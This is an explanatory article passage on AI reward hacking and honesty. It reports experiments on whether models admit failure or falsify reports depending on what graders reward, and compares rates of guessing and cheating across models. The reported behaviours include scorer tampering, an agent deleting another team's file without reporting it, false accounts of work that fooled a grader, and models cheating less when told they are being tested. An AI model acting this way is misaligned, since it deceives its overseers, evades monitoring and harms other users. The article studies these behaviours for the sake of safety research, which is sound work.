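The researchers then turned to honesty about failure. The new documents described tasks that an agent can't finish without breaking a constraint. For one copy, they implied that graders reward finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, they implied that graders reward an honest admission of failure and that the leadership wants the task done.

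In the first test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete a coding task without it. In the second, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved similarly whichever set of documents it had learned from, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on which behavior it believed graders reward.

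This suggests that announcing a reward for honestly reporting failure could change what such a model does. If the coding agent believes that saying "I'm stuck" earns credit, it may be more willing to say it. But the same sensitivity would make it less honest if it believed that graders count only finished tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that such good behavior could disappear when the oversight changes or the model realizes that nobody is monitoring it.

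The experiment's documents described graders that reward either completion or honesty, whereas a secondary reward gives full credit for completion and partial credit for honesty. An agent that can earn 1 for passing the tests and 0.4 for admitting failure has to weigh the two against its chance of success, and nobody tested whether a model would do that when the rewards are only described to it. The model's beliefs about the graders also came from fine-tuning, so promising a reward in a prompt might have less effect.

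The comparison within each checkpoint is controlled because the two copies differ only in the documents. The measure also passed some checks. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points for comprehensions, versus 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. When the researchers trained one model to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership, each model's gaps on short Python tasks favored the authority it had learned to please.

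The increase during training is harder to explain, since all the checkpoints come from one run. Flawed graders may have caused it, or reinforcement learning in general may have. To find out whether a secondary reward for honest failure would slow the increase, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with that reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses questions like this with a mathematical framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common.

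Anthropic has published related observations in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior. A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, because it can think about how it will be graded and still do what the user wants.

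### How often deployed models guess

An abstention reward is meant to change how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, and tests of released models show this behavior. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports results in two 2026 articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November). Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

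| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 4% |

This rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it differs from the overall error rate. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest is wrong on 6.6%.

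One can't conclude from these figures that Google rewards its models for abstaining and OpenAI doesn't, because the same reward can lead to very different rates of guessing. In controlled experiments with the same fixed reward of $c = 0.5$, Qwen2.5-7B in *KARL* guessed on 6% of the questions it didn't get right, and Qwen3-4B in Jha and colleagues' medical exams guessed on 63%. That gap is as wide as the one between the deployed models, but the experiments also differed in their questions and in how well the models could answer them. Before *KARL*'s training, Qwen2.5-7B guessed on 58%, almost the same share as GPT-6.2 Astra.

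A developer could also get a low rate without any abstention reward, for example by fine-tuning the model on examples of "I don't know". Success-only training eliminated abstention in *KARL*. If it does the same in larger models, the figures make it unlikely that any of these four got its final training on factual questions that way.

### How often deployed models cheat

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched that week. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

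According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines Faisal's figures with one from Gray Swan's own page and three from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

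| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results compare models from different developers, so they don't directly show that cheating has decreased over time. Earlier figures for OpenAI and Anthropic models were higher. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates in hacking exercises from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But those exercises differ from Gray Swan's scenarios, so the drop to 0.8% could come partly from the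 change of test.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that can't be completed honestly, where the right response is to say so. The second figure in each pair is the rate when the prompt told the model not to hack.

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
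| Coding | 45.0% / 37.5% | 37.5% / 20.0% |
| Using a graphical interface | 24.0% / 31.6% | 13.3% / 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every condition and responded better to the instruction. Something in its development improved how it handles tasks it can't do, but rates like these aren't enough to determine what. Anthropic might have rewarded honest failure, penalized hacks, repaired faulty training tasks or removed examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data.

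Low rates may also depend on the model knowing that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, adding the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They could mean that the model has learned which behavior graders of such tests reward, or only that it has learned to recognize artificial situations.

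In peralice's own larger benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both 4.1%. Some of Fable 5.2's reports were also false. The model described solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. Its account was so convincing that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had made mistakes. A judge that rewarded honest reports without checking the code could be fooled in the same way. AISI also concluded from its tests that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked", according to CyberScoop.

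Cheating and guessing may have a common cause. *Why do models task game* reports that, across many models, the ones that cheat more as agents also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't fit this pattern well, since it has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test and the highest guessing rate of the four models above. One exception doesn't refute a correlation, and Astra's guessing rate comes from factual questions, not questions about invented tools. Still, a developer can't assume that an agent that rarely hacks tests will also admit when it doesn't know something.
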